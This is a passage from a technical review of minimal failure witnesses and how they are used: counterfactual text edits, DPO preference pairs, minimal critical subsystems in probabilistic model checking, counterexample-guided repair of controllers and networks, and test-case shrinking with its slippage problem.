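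In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) tried to make edits more varied by supplying new words for them. Their system searches millions of sentences for text related to the original but with the opposite label, and the language model GPT-3 then uses words from that text in its edit. In one hostile film review, GPT-3 replaced "lamentable" with "spectacular", a word from a sentence the search had found.

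The clearest comparison is with GPT-3 editing without the search. On language inference, GPT-3 alone made 1,400 negation edits, and adding the search cut this to 691. Training with GPT-3's own edits lowered accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 64.4%, while training with CORE's edits raised it to 72.6%. The improvement depended on a good search, because accuracy fell to 60.5% when Dixit and colleagues used simple word matching to find the text. These scores are much higher than Joshi and He's because the classifier was a newer model trained on all of MNLI.

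Training on CORE's edited film reviews also gave better results than training on human minimal edits for some unfamiliar text. The score on one set of Twitter posts was 78.1% with CORE's edits and 75.8% with the human edits, even though about 41% of CORE's edited reviews had the wrong label. The human edits did better on expert-edited reviews, at 86.7% against 84.6%.

These gains don't come from variety alone, because CORE's edits were also about three times as large as the human ones. Dixit and colleagues' main measure of diversity doesn't separate variety from size, since it compares each edit with its own original and so mostly measures how much the text changed. The drop in negation edits is better evidence of variety.

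### Pairs of good and bad answers

Developers now often train large language models on *preference pairs*, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the model so that the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. A pair resembles a minimal edit when its two answers differ only slightly, and the worse answer may also be a real failure if the model itself wrote it.

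D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, built such pairs for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The model answered 32,000 prompts, and the stronger GPT-4 Turbo improved each answer while changing as little as possible. In a second dataset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer from scratch. In a third, Llama produced two answers and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one.

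They trained with DPO and with their own method, APO-zero, which explicitly makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The table gives the change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers:

| Better answer | Edit distance in characters | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of Llama's answer | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
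| Better of two Llama answers | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| New GPT-4 Turbo answer | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

Revisions worked much better than new answers from the same strong model. Training Llama just to imitate the new answers raised its June score by 2.45 points, so the answers themselves were not bad. The harm came from contrasting them with Llama's own answers, probably because the two differed in many ways unrelated to quality.

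Revision's advantage over choosing between two Llama answers is less certain. It is 3 points in June and 0.6 in August with APO-zero, and it disappears with DPO. Each figure also comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, picked using the test itself. Averaging over the checkpoints still favours revision with APO-zero by 2 to 3 points. The revisions were hardly minimal, since they were only 12% closer to the originals than two separate Llama answers were to each other.

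DPO has a problem with pairs of similar answers. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the better one to 5% and the worse one to 1%. The DPO loss improves because the better answer is now five times as likely as the worse one, but 14 percentage points have moved to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that those other answers can be worse than both. In one experiment, training a Llama model to prefer refusals of unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The main cause was pairs that the model represented internally in similar ways, and removing them largely prevented the drop. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes another remedy, which adds a penalty whenever the better answer becomes less likely than it was before training.

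Choosing pairs only for their similarity also removes much of what a model could learn. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, paired Llama 2's answers to each prompt in different ways and measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of a GPT-4 model. Llama 2 won 12.6% of comparisons before training. Training on the pairs with the largest difference in quality raised this to 22.4%, as did training on pairs with a large difference in quality relative to how much the two answers differed. Training on the most similar pairs raised it to only 14.8%.

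Distance mattered more for a newer model, Llama 3.2. Considering it along with quality raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. Small differences therefore seem to help when they leave out irrelevant variation but keep a clear gap in quality. When Huang and Goyal always preferred one model's answers over another's, the preferred answers contained more emojis, and the trained model picked up such irrelevant habits. Llama 3.2's win rate fell from 14.2% to 10.3%.

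Other studies also support using pairs with a clear gap in quality. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports poor results from pairs whose answers a scoring model rated almost equally. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. They kept the source of the worse solutions fixed and took the better ones from increasingly capable models. As the gap widened, mathematics scores barely changed, but science and programming scores rose steadily.

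Widening the gap also improved the better solutions, so this doesn't show that close pairs teach less. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that a larger gap helps mainly because the better solutions improve. Lee and colleagues also found that the obvious difference within a pair may not be the one that matters. Training improved mathematics scores by 1 to 2 points whether the preferred solution was right or wrong, and even when only the rejected one was right.

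Some researchers try to control which differences a model learns. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a model to score answers, using pairs that differ mainly in one relevant quality. Because an edit can also change irrelevant features, such as the use of bullet points, the method adds pairs in which neither answer addresses the question and labels them as ties. This should teach the model to ignore bullet points when the content doesn't answer the question.

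Others start from mistakes a model has made. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) trains a model to extract labelled information from patients' messages. It takes correct outputs and introduces small errors based on the model's own, such as swapping a label for one the model often confuses with it. *RePair* (2026) is even closer to training on a smallest witness. It takes an item that a search system wrongly returned, generates several corrected versions, and keeps the one most similar to the original. The system then trains on the mistake and its near-minimal correction, much as Winston's program learned from an arch and a near miss.

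## Smallest failing parts of probabilistic systems, and retraining on them

One misclassified photograph or review is a complete failure witness, because it shows that the classifier gets that input wrong. But some requirements allow occasional failures. An engineer may require only that a robot's chance of crashing is at most 1 in 100, and a single crash is compatible with that. A witness against this requirement has to show that crashes are too likely, so it usually has to include more of the system than one execution.

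### Why one bad execution is not enough

Engineers can check such a requirement on a *Markov chain*, a model with a set of states, a starting state and a fixed probability for each move between states, regardless of how the system reached its current state. Software can calculate the chance that the system ever crashes by solving a set of linear equations, one for each state.

If that chance exceeds the limit λ, the engineer will want to know why. In *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Han, Katoen and Damman define a counterexample as a set of crashing paths whose probabilities add up to more than λ. One path is enough only if its probability exceeds λ, but in most systems each path is very unlikely.

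Suppose a machine crashes with probability 0.001 in any given second, shuts down safely with probability 0.001, and otherwise keeps running. It eventually crashes with probability 0.5, but the most likely crashing path, a crash in the first second, has probability 0.001. If the limit on the probability of crashing is 0.25, a counterexample needs at least 347 paths, one for each of the first 347 seconds. Han and colleagues found that, in a protocol that lets computers in a ring elect a leader, the number of paths can grow doubly exponentially with the protocol's settings.

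### Critical subsystems

All 347 paths use the same two states, "running" and "crashed", so those two states make a much shorter witness. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues study witnesses of this kind in *Minimal Critical Subsystems for Discrete-Time Markov Models*. A subsystem keeps some of the chain's states and the moves between them, with their original probabilities, and a move to a removed state counts as safe. The subsystem is *critical* if the chance of a crash inside it is above λ. Removing states cannot raise that chance, so a critical subsystem proves that the whole system breaks the requirement.

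To find the critical subsystem with the fewest states, Wimmer and colleagues give each state *s* two variables. The first, *x*(*s*), is 1 if the subsystem keeps the state and 0 if it doesn't. The second, *p*(*s*), is a number from 0 to 1 for the chance of a crash from *s* inside the subsystem. A solver then minimises

Σ *x*(*s*) − ½ *p*(start)

under four conditions:

- *p*(start) > λ;
- *p*(*s*) = *x*(*s*) for every crash state;
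- *p*(*s*) ≤ *x*(*s*) for every other state;
- *p*(*s*) ≤ Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) *p*(*s*′) for every other state, where *P*(*s*, *s*′) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′.

The first condition makes the subsystem critical. The third sets the crash chance of removed states to zero, and the fourth stops the solver from assigning a state a higher chance than its moves allow. The term with the half breaks ties in favour of the subsystem with the highest crash chance. It always counts for less than one state, so it never makes the solver keep an extra one.

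### A witness too small to guide the repair

From its start, a system moves to A, B or C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. These states lead to a crash with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and otherwise the system ends safely. The limit is 0.25. Every critical subsystem must contain the start and the crash state, so the only choice is which of A, B and C to keep:

| States kept | Chance of a crash | Critical? |
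|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | no |
| B | 0.27 | yes |
| C | 0.06 | no |
| A and B | 0.47 | yes |
| A and C | 0.26 | yes |
| B and C | 0.33 | yes |
| A, B and C | 0.53 | yes |

The smallest critical subsystem goes through B alone. If an engineer makes B perfectly safe, every crash in that subsystem disappears, but the whole system still crashes with probability 0.26, which doesn't meet the requirement.

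A critical subsystem only has to exceed the limit, so repairing it may not bring the total down to the limit. Here the total exceeds the limit by 0.53 − 0.25 = 0.28, but the subsystem accounts for only 0.27. This can happen whenever the total is more than twice the limit. It is less of a problem in chains whose paths pass through several dangerous states, because making one state safe also prevents crashes on paths that leave the subsystem.

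A weaker repair could lower B's crash chance only from 0.9 to 0.83. The probability of crashing through B would then fall to 0.249, so the original witness would no longer be critical, but the whole system would still crash with probability 0.509. An engineer who checked only the old witness would accept this repair.

If the engineer makes B safe and searches again, the new witness is A with C, which have a total crash probability of 0.26. Lowering A's crash chance from 0.5 to 0.475 then brings the total to exactly 0.25. A and C were already a locally minimal witness before the first repair, since removing either one leaves too little crash probability for a witness. A tool that deletes one state at a time would have found them if it had happened to delete B first.

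Knowing that B's subsystem is the smallest adds very little. The only smaller candidate contains just the start and crash states, with no move between them. The tie-breaking term also implies that A and C contribute at most 0.27 each, but the total could still be anything from 0.27 to 0.81. For the earlier threshold rules, the same kind of guarantee was enough to identify the whole fault.

### Finding the smallest subsystem

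Calculating the chance that a given chain crashes is easy, but finding its smallest critical subsystem is not. Wimmer and colleagues conjectured that deciding whether a critical subsystem with at most *k* states exists is NP-complete, which would mean that no efficient method is known. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) proved this even for chains without loops in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*.

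The problem is easy if the chain branches like a tree, as the worked example would if each route had its own crash state. But *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* (Jantsch, Piribauer and Baier, 2021) showed that it is NP-hard even for chains that depart only slightly from this shape, in which the states can be divided into a line of blocks, each with at most six states, and every move stays in its block or goes to the next one.

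Solvers can still handle many practical cases. Wimmer and colleagues compared their exact method with an earlier heuristic on two protocols, including Crowds, which hides who sent a web request by passing it between users. The bad event in Crowds is that a dishonest user identifies the sender:

| Model | States | Limit | Smallest critical subsystem | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds, 4 rounds of messages | 3,515 | 0.09 | 72 | 94 |
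| Crowds, 6 rounds | 18,817 | 0.09 | 72 | 145 |
| Crowds, 8 rounds | 68,740 | 0.09 | 72 | 198 |
| Leader election | 3,902 | 0.5 | 1,953 | 2,103 |

In Crowds, the smallest witness stayed the same while the model grew nearly twentyfold. In leader election, the smallest witness contained half the model, so a smallest witness may still be far too large to read. A commercial solver took about two and a half minutes on the largest Crowds model, while a free one failed to finish in two hours.

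### Learning from an expert and from counterexamples

Four studies used counterexamples to retrain controllers or networks over repeated rounds. None compared the smallest counterexamples with larger ones, so they are evidence about whether this retraining works, but not about whether choosing the smallest ones helps.

In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) trained agents to imitate an expert. Experts usually demonstrate only successes, so an agent may not learn what to avoid. In an 8-by-8 grid, the expert had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. After training on 10,000 demonstrations without any unsafe steps, the agent had an 82.6% chance of doing so.

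Their method adds a check to each round:

1. The agent infers how rewarding each state is and works out a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward.
2. A model checker calculates the policy's chance of reaching an unsafe state.
3. If the chance is too high, a tool such as COMICS returns a counterexample, a set of unsafe paths whose joint probability exceeds the limit.
4. The agent infers new rewards that separate its safe policies from the counterexamples, while still trying to match the expert. After each failed check, it gives more weight to safety.

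With a limit of 5% in the grid, the final policy had a 4.2% chance of entering an unsafe cell, far below the expert's. Zhou and Li also tested the method on cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The unsafe event is that the pole leans too far while the cart is too far to the same side:

| Policy | Chance of the unsafe event | Average steps upright | Rounds |
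|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 49.1% | 165 | 2 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 | – |
| Limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 10 |
| Limit 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 10 |
| Limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 | 22 |
| Limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 | 50 |

The method starts from a policy known to be safe and can only return policies that pass the check, so meeting the limit is not evidence that the agent learned well from its counterexamples. Better evidence is that the agent kept most of its skill at the 10% limit, whereas the safest policy let the pole fall. At the 5% limit, the agent lost about half its skill and used all 50 rounds allowed. The safety figures come from a model that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, so the figures are only as accurate as that model.

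Zhou and Li put "minimal" in brackets when they describe their counterexamples. But Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues point out in *Minimal Counterexamples for Linear-Time Probabilistic Verification* that the COMICS method for finding critical subsystems doesn't guarantee minimality. They found that heuristics could produce subsystems up to a hundred times larger than necessary.

The size of a counterexample may matter little to this learner. The agent receives only an average of the features of the states along the paths, so a small set of paths and a large one with the same average would lead to the same rewards. Zhou and Li suggest saving time by generating counterexamples for a lower limit than the real one. The resulting paths might be too unlikely to refute the actual requirement, but they would still show the agent where the danger is.

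### Retraining a network where its decisions are dangerous

*Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that see only part of their surroundings. In one task, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. A recurrent neural network, which can remember earlier inputs, learned to choose the agent's moves.

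In each round, they extracted a strategy from the network and used a model checker to calculate its chance of success. They marked a state as critical if the chance of failure from it was above a chosen threshold. Their counterexample was every decision that might lead to a critical state. They used a linear program to adjust the strategy at these decisions, then retrained the network on new simulated runs from the critical states.

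This counterexample is deliberately broad. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.25 would mark both A and B, since the system crashes from them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9. Making both safe would leave a total crash probability of 0.06, well within the limit. From the smallest critical subsystem, the engineer would have identified only B.

Carr and colleagues always ran ten rounds. On a 6-by-6 grid, the number of critical states fell as the chance of success rose. On a 4-by-4 grid, the final strategy succeeded with probability 0.82, or 0.92 when the strategy was given some added memory. An existing solver reached 0.93 on that grid but ran out of memory at 5 by 5. The new method reached 0.95 on a 30-by-30 grid with about four million states, using training data from a 10-by-10 grid.

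These are good results for a large planning problem, but they don't isolate the effect of the counterexamples. Carr and colleagues didn't compare the method with retraining on the same number of runs from ordinary states. The linear program also corrected the strategy before the network trained on the new data, so the network learned from suggested improvements as well as from failures.

### New failures after each round

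An image classifier rarely has a complete model that software can check, so researchers have to search for its failures. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) did this for a network that detects cars in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*. They generated road scenes by varying 14 settings, including the background, the positions of the cars and the brightness. They placed the cars themselves, so they knew the correct answers.

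They trained the detector on 1,500 scenes and then collected scenes that it got badly wrong. They added 750 failures to the training data and kept others for testing. The table shows precision, the share of reported cars that were real, and recall, the share of real cars that the detector found. The test failures came from a mixture of all the search methods:

| Added to the training data | Precision | Recall |
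|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped or blurred copies | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Failures found at random | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Failures from evenly spread settings | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Random failures kept a minimum distance apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| 250 failures chosen by common features | 76.6% | 88.1% |

Training on failures helped the detector with failures it had not seen. But the failures were also new scenes, unlike the altered copies, so some of the gain may have come simply because the scenes were new. A control with 750 new scenes that the detector already handled would have shown how much of the gain came from training on failures.

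The evidence that variety helps is mixed. Evenly spread settings gave the best precision, which Dreossi and colleagues attribute to their greater diversity. But failures forced to be a minimum distance apart gave no improvement over random ones. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit that includes the method, lets users choose between samplers that find diverse failures and samplers that find similar ones.

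Information about common causes of failure seems to have reduced the number of failures needed for retraining. For the last row, the researchers looked for settings that often occurred together in failures and concentrated the search on those combinations. With 250 added images, the detector did about as well as with 750 random failures.

They also repeated the whole process, this time searching at random. In each round they tried four amounts of added data, kept the best detector and looked for new failures. These are the precision figures:

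| Detector | Ordinary scenes | Failures of the original | Failures after round 1 | Failures after round 2 | Time to find its failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | – | – | 6 hours |
| After round 1 | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | – | 14 hours |
| After round 2 | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% | 26 hours |
| After round 3 | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% | stopped after 50 hours |

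Each round fixed many of the latest failures, and the next search found more. The new failures took longer to find, which suggests that they were rarer, but the detector's precision was lower on each new set. Round 3 also slightly lowered precision on the two older sets. A high score on one set of failures was therefore a poor predictor of the detector's score on the next.

Retraining one component may also leave the larger system unsafe. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) describes an obstacle detector inside an automatic braking system. After retraining on images it had misclassified, the detector reached about 92% accuracy on validation images. The car braked earlier but still hit obstacles placed in adversarial positions, at a lower speed than before.

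### The worst counterexample or any counterexample

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies repair with a verifier that can prove when no counterexamples are left. It compares a verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds with one that searches for the worst, the input that violates the requirement by the most. The comparison is by severity, so the worst counterexample counts as "smallest" only if counterexamples are ordered with the largest violation first, which Jha and Seshia's general definition would allow.

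In theory, the choice of counterexample can determine whether the repair ever finishes. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, θ, and outputs θ − *x*. The output must not be negative for any *x* from 0 to 1, so θ must be at least 1. Each round of repair sets θ to the value closest to zero that satisfies the requirement on all counterexamples so far.

θ starts at 0. A verifier that may return any counterexample could return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each time, θ moves just far enough to fix the latest counterexample, so it never reaches 1/2. Returning the worst counterexample, *x* = 1, completes the repair in one round.

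Low counterexamples are a poor choice for this learner. There is no smallest one, because every *x* above θ fails, but a verifier that tries inputs in steps of 0.001 and returns the lowest failure it finds would need 1,000 rounds. Like the learner that could only add table entries, this one makes the least change that fixes the case it is given.

Boetius and colleagues prove that repair using the worst counterexamples always finishes for linear models with linear requirements, because the worst input is always at one of the finitely many corners of the permitted region. They also prove that it finishes for single neurons, but leave the question open for whole neural networks with bounded inputs.

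In their experiments, the verifier returned one counterexample per requirement at a time, which separated the effect of its severity from the effect of having more of them:

| Networks | Cases | Repaired with the worst | Repaired with any | Accuracy with the worst | Accuracy with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 96% | 100% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 34 | about 82% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
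| Particle collisions | 100 | 90% | 90% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Database index | 50 | 92% | 92% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

For the aircraft networks, accuracy means agreement with the original network on inputs that needed no repair. On the digit and aircraft networks, using the worst counterexamples led to fewer repair rounds more often than not. But they took so long to find that repair with any counterexample was usually faster overall, and some repairs with the worst ones timed out. Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of the endless repairs that their theory allows.

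On the digits, a fast attack that looks for large violations, but doesn't guarantee finding the worst one, did even better. Running this attack first and switching to the verifier when it found nothing more gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases. Using only the worst counterexamples was never the fastest.

A successfully repaired network in these experiments had no counterexamples left within its requirement, unlike Dreossi and colleagues' detector. The requirement for the aircraft networks covered every encounter with a distant, slow intruder. The requirement for the digit networks covered only small changes to 25 chosen training images, so a repaired network could still fail on similar changes to any other image.

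## What shrinking a failing test keeps and loses

Boetius and colleagues' verifiers passed each counterexample directly to the repair step. Software testers usually shrink a failing test first, using a tool that checks only whether each smaller version still fails. What a repairer can learn from the shrunken test depends on how well that check captures the original fault.

### Deleting pieces

The program that cut the crashing Mozilla page down to one tag uses an algorithm that Zeller and Hildebrandt call *ddmin*. It splits a failing input into two chunks of about equal size and then works as follows:

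1. Test each chunk on its own. If one triggers the failure, discard everything else and start again with two chunks.
2. Otherwise, test the input with each chunk removed in turn. If one of these inputs fails, keep it and continue with one chunk fewer, so that the chunks stay the same size.
3. If nothing has failed, double the number of chunks, up to one per item, and repeat.
4. Stop when each chunk is a single item and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

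Suppose an input has eight items, and the program fails whenever items 3 and 6 are both present. Leaving out repeated tests, the run looks like this:

| Current input | Chunks | Tests that pass | Test that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12345678 | 2 | 1234, 5678 | – |
| 12345678 | 4 | 12, 34, 56, 78 | 345678 |
| 345678 | 3 | 3478 | 3456 |
| 3456 | 2 | – | – |
| 3456 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 456 | 356 |
| 356 | 3 | – | 36 |
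| 36 | 2 | – | – |

The search takes 16 tests, whereas checking every subset would take 254. Shrinking an input of *n* items takes at most *n*² + 3*n* tests. If one item alone causes the failure, about 2 log₂ *n* are enough. For eight items, that is 88 tests at worst and 6 at best.

Most of the shrinking often happens early. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft of the 2002 paper, describes a 755-character C program that crashed the GCC compiler. Two tests cut it to 188 characters, and 731 more tests cut it to 77.

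In the table, ddmin finds the smallest failing input, but it doesn't always. Suppose the program also fails when item 7 is present without item 8, so the smallest failing input is 7 alone. Every test in the table contains either both 7 and 8 or neither, so all 16 results stay the same, and ddmin still returns 3 and 6 without going back to the items it discarded.

### Shrinking generated inputs

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates random inputs to look for ones that break it. The failing inputs it finds are often much larger than necessary. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) shows a failing search tree with 31 nodes, only one of which was needed to trigger the fault.

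QuickCheck, the Haskell library that popularised this kind of testing, shrinks an input with a function that lists smaller versions of it. The library moves to the first version that still fails, gets a new list for that one, and continues until nothing on the list fails. It never backtracks, so the order of the list matters.

The program from the opening example is wrong for every number from 37 upwards. If the shrinking function generates 0, then half the current number, then three quarters of it, and so on up to the number minus one, the library starts from 5,812 and moves through 2,906, 1,453, 727, 364, 182, 91, 46, 41 and 39 to 37. It then tries 0, 19, 28, 33, 35 and 36. The program handles all of these correctly, so the library reports 37.

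The shrinking function is separate from the code that generates inputs, so it can produce invalid ones, such as a search tree with its keys out of order. Hypothesis avoids this by shrinking the random choices behind an input instead of the input itself. MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, illustrate this with a program that crashes on lopsided trees. The generator reads a string of bits, where 1 creates a branch with two subtrees and 0 creates a leaf. Hypothesis applies MacIver's order, shortest first and then alphabetical, to these strings:

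1. The first failing tree comes from 1101101100001101101001000.
2. Replacing a long run of bits with a zero turns a subtree into a leaf and leaves 101101101001000.
3. Doing this again leaves 1011000.
4. Swapping two bits gives 1010100, the smallest string that produces a lopsided tree.

The library reruns the generator on each new string, so a generator that makes only valid inputs also gives valid shrunken ones.

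Hypothesis, too, can stop at a local minimum. MacIver (2020) discusses a test that puts three numbers through ten rounds of arithmetic and fails if the result ends in 09. On different runs, Hypothesis shrank the failing input to (5, 6, 5), (0, 4, 0) and (−114, −114, −26354). (0, 4, 0) is probably the smallest by the library's own ordering, but small changes to the inputs change the result unpredictably, so neighbouring inputs give the shrinker little guidance.

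Keles and colleagues planted faults in small programs and tried to find the smallest input that triggered each one, by testing inputs exhaustively from the smallest up. For one kind of search tree, they found it in a reasonable time for only 34 of 58 tasks. Guaranteeing that no smaller input fails, which helped the learners in the proofs so much, therefore takes a lot of computation even for toy programs.

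### The same failure or just any failure

Hypothesis' *When multiple bugs attack* describes a function that averages a list of numbers, with a test that the average lies between the smallest and the largest. The test can fail because of a rounding error, for instance on three copies of 3002399751580415. It also fails on the empty list, which has no smallest number. Since no list is shorter, a shrinker that accepts any failure will end at the empty list.

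This is *slippage*, where the shrinker starts with a test that triggers one fault and ends with a test that triggers another. A developer who sees only the empty list may write a robust fix for empty lists and leave the original rounding error in place.

Sometimes the shrunken test shows no fault in the program being tested. MacIver (2019) describes a test that compiles a C program at several optimisation levels and checks that the results agree. A disagreement reveals a compiler fault only if the C program avoids operations that the language leaves undefined. Deleting a line, such as one that gives a variable its first value, can introduce an undefined operation, and the compiler may then legitimately produce different results. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012) found in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* that the standard deletion method typically left C tests that were too large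 or even invalid.

A stricter check reduces slippage but also limits how far the test can shrink. Zeller fed random characters to six Unix programs and shrank the 42 inputs that caused crashes. He first accepted any crash, then only crashes at the same point in the code as the original, reached through the same chain of function calls. In 22 of the 42 cases, the shrunken input was larger under the stricter check. The smallest input found for FLEX grew from 2,121 characters to 6,749, and one TROFF input shrank to 393 characters instead of 3.

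Some of the 22 may not be slips, because one fault can cause crashes in several ways. Zeller also warns against making the check too strict. If the check compared the program's entire memory, almost every character of the original input would count as essential.

### How often the fault changes

Chen, Groce and colleagues measured slippage in *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (2013), using thousands of randomly generated programs that exposed faults in GCC or in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. To identify the fault each test triggered, they tried to build versions of the software with just one fault repaired and see which version changed the test's outcome. Where they couldn't isolate a repair, they classified the tests by hand.

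Holmes, Groce and Alipour, in *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage* (2016), tested SpiderMonkey again with a simpler shrinker. They also planted pairs of faults in a short Python program for balanced search trees, so they could check each fault separately.

| Software | Study | Failing tests | Share that slipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC, crashes | Chen and colleagues | 2,501 | 0.04% (1 test) |
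| GCC, wrong output | Chen and colleagues | 1,298 | 1.2% (15 tests) |
| SpiderMonkey | Chen and colleagues | 2,603 | 23% |
| SpiderMonkey | Holmes and colleagues | 113 | 2.7% (3 tests) |
| Search tree with two planted faults | Holmes and colleagues | 7,500 | about 8% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that slippage depends on how many faults the software has. A shrinker passes through many intermediate tests, and in buggy software one of them is more likely to trigger a different fault, which the shrinker then follows instead. SpiderMonkey 1.6 had faults in fairly basic features, while GCC 4.3.0 was more mature. The blog post *Reducers are Fuzzers* also reports that shrinking often triggers unrelated bugs.

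Shrinking tests further also seems to increase the risk of slippage, although a sample of 113 tests is small. Holmes and colleagues used the same version of SpiderMonkey and attribute their much lower slippage figure to deleting only whole lines. Chen and colleagues' tool also deleted single characters and simplified expressions, cutting tests from over 100 kilobytes to an average of 68 bytes.

Some cases can be much worse than the average. In the search-tree program, about 8% of the fault pairs had harmful slippage, and for some of those pairs, shrinking lost a fault in up to 83% of tests.

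Despite slippage, shrunken tests carried useful information about causes. After shrinking, the 2,501 GCC crash tests contained only 704 different texts. Chen and colleagues then ordered the shrunken SpiderMonkey tests so that each one differed as much as possible from those before it. The first 15 tests revealed 11 faults, compared with an expected five for 15 tests picked at random. Ordering the unshrunken tests the same way was hardly better than ordering them randomly. Shrinking removed irrelevant differences between tests, which made it easier to choose a varied set.

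### Keeping more than one result

A shrinker can keep several small failures instead of one. Since version 3.29.0, Hypothesis has grouped failures by the type of error and the line that raised it, and it shrinks each group separately. For the averaging test, it reports both the empty list and a list containing "not a number", a value that computers use for undefined results. But the rounding error and "not a number" both fail on the same line with the same type of error, so Hypothesis puts them in one group and doesn't report the rounding error.

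Holmes and colleagues tested two methods that need no such labels. The first, which they call *blocking*, removes parts of the shrunken test from the original and shrinks what remains, provided it still fails. Suppose that in an eight-item test, items 3 and 6 together trigger one fault and item 7 triggers another. ddmin reduces the test to items 5 through 8, then to 7 and 8, then to 7 alone, losing the first fault. Blocking removes item 7 from the original test and, because the other seven items still fail, shrinks them to 3 and 6. The second method runs ddmin ten times, trying deletions in a different random order each time.

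In the search-tree program, each original test revealed an average of 1.08 faults, and its shrunken version revealed 1.05. Blocking raised the shrunken average to 1.14 but took about seven times as long as a single ddmin run. Repeated shrinking raised it to 1.11 and took about ten times as long. Among tests that had lost a fault, blocking recovered it in 56% of cases and repeated shrinking in 33%.

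Blocking recovered none of the faults lost in the three SpiderMonkey tests that slipped, and repeated shrinking recovered one. But repeated shrinking found 10 different faults across the 113 tests, while the original tests had revealed eight. Slippage can therefore help someone who wants to find as many faults as possible, as long as the original fault isn't lost.

Another option is to avoid generating tests for faults that developers already know about. *Find More Bugs with QuickCheck!* (Hughes, Norell and Smallbone, 2016) does this by adapting the random generation. In three settings, its method rediscovered known faults less often than an existing style of random testing, and sometimes found faults that the existing style missed. Avoiding known faults leaves fewer common faults that a test for a rare fault could trigger instead when it is shrunk. But Holmes and colleagues note that the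 method relies on analysing patterns of program calls, which is hard when a test is arbitrary text.

### When simplifying removes the cause

Some shrinkers also rewrite what they keep, for instance by replacing large numbers with small ones. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which this removed the condition that caused the failure.

The faulty program tracked groups of numbered points and had to report the *k*-th largest number in a group. It stored the 20 largest numbers for each group. When two groups merged, it copied only ten numbers from one of them, so some large numbers disappeared and later answers were wrong. The shrinker deleted unnecessary queries and then renumbered the remaining points 1, 2, 3 and so on. The program now gave the right answers, and the shrinker stopped without making the input any smaller.

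Yang and colleagues say the fault depended on the absolute size of the numbers. But the program they describe only compares numbers with each other, so renumbering the points in the same order should have preserved the fault. The shrinker may instead have changed the order, for example by numbering the points as they appeared in the file. Either way, it treated the numbers as arbitrary when the fault depended on them.

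The fix was to rerun the check right after renumbering and restore the old numbers if the failure had disappeared. The shrinker could then continue deleting queries. Unlike slippage, this problem is easy to detect, because the failure disappears instead of changing into a different one.

Yang and colleagues had a language model write this shrinker. They gave the model a description of each programming task and an example of a ddmin script, and it wrote a script for that task. The scripts successfully shrank 95% of 200 failing inputs. When the same model tried to write a shorter failing input directly, it succeeded for only 40%, and at 37 times the cost, because it had to read the whole input. A script can test thousands of deletions and undo those that make the failure disappear, while a model that rewrites the input in one go has to guess which parts cause the failure. But the scripts have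 the usual weakness of checking only whether the faulty program and a correct one give different answers, so they can't distinguish between two faults in the same program.

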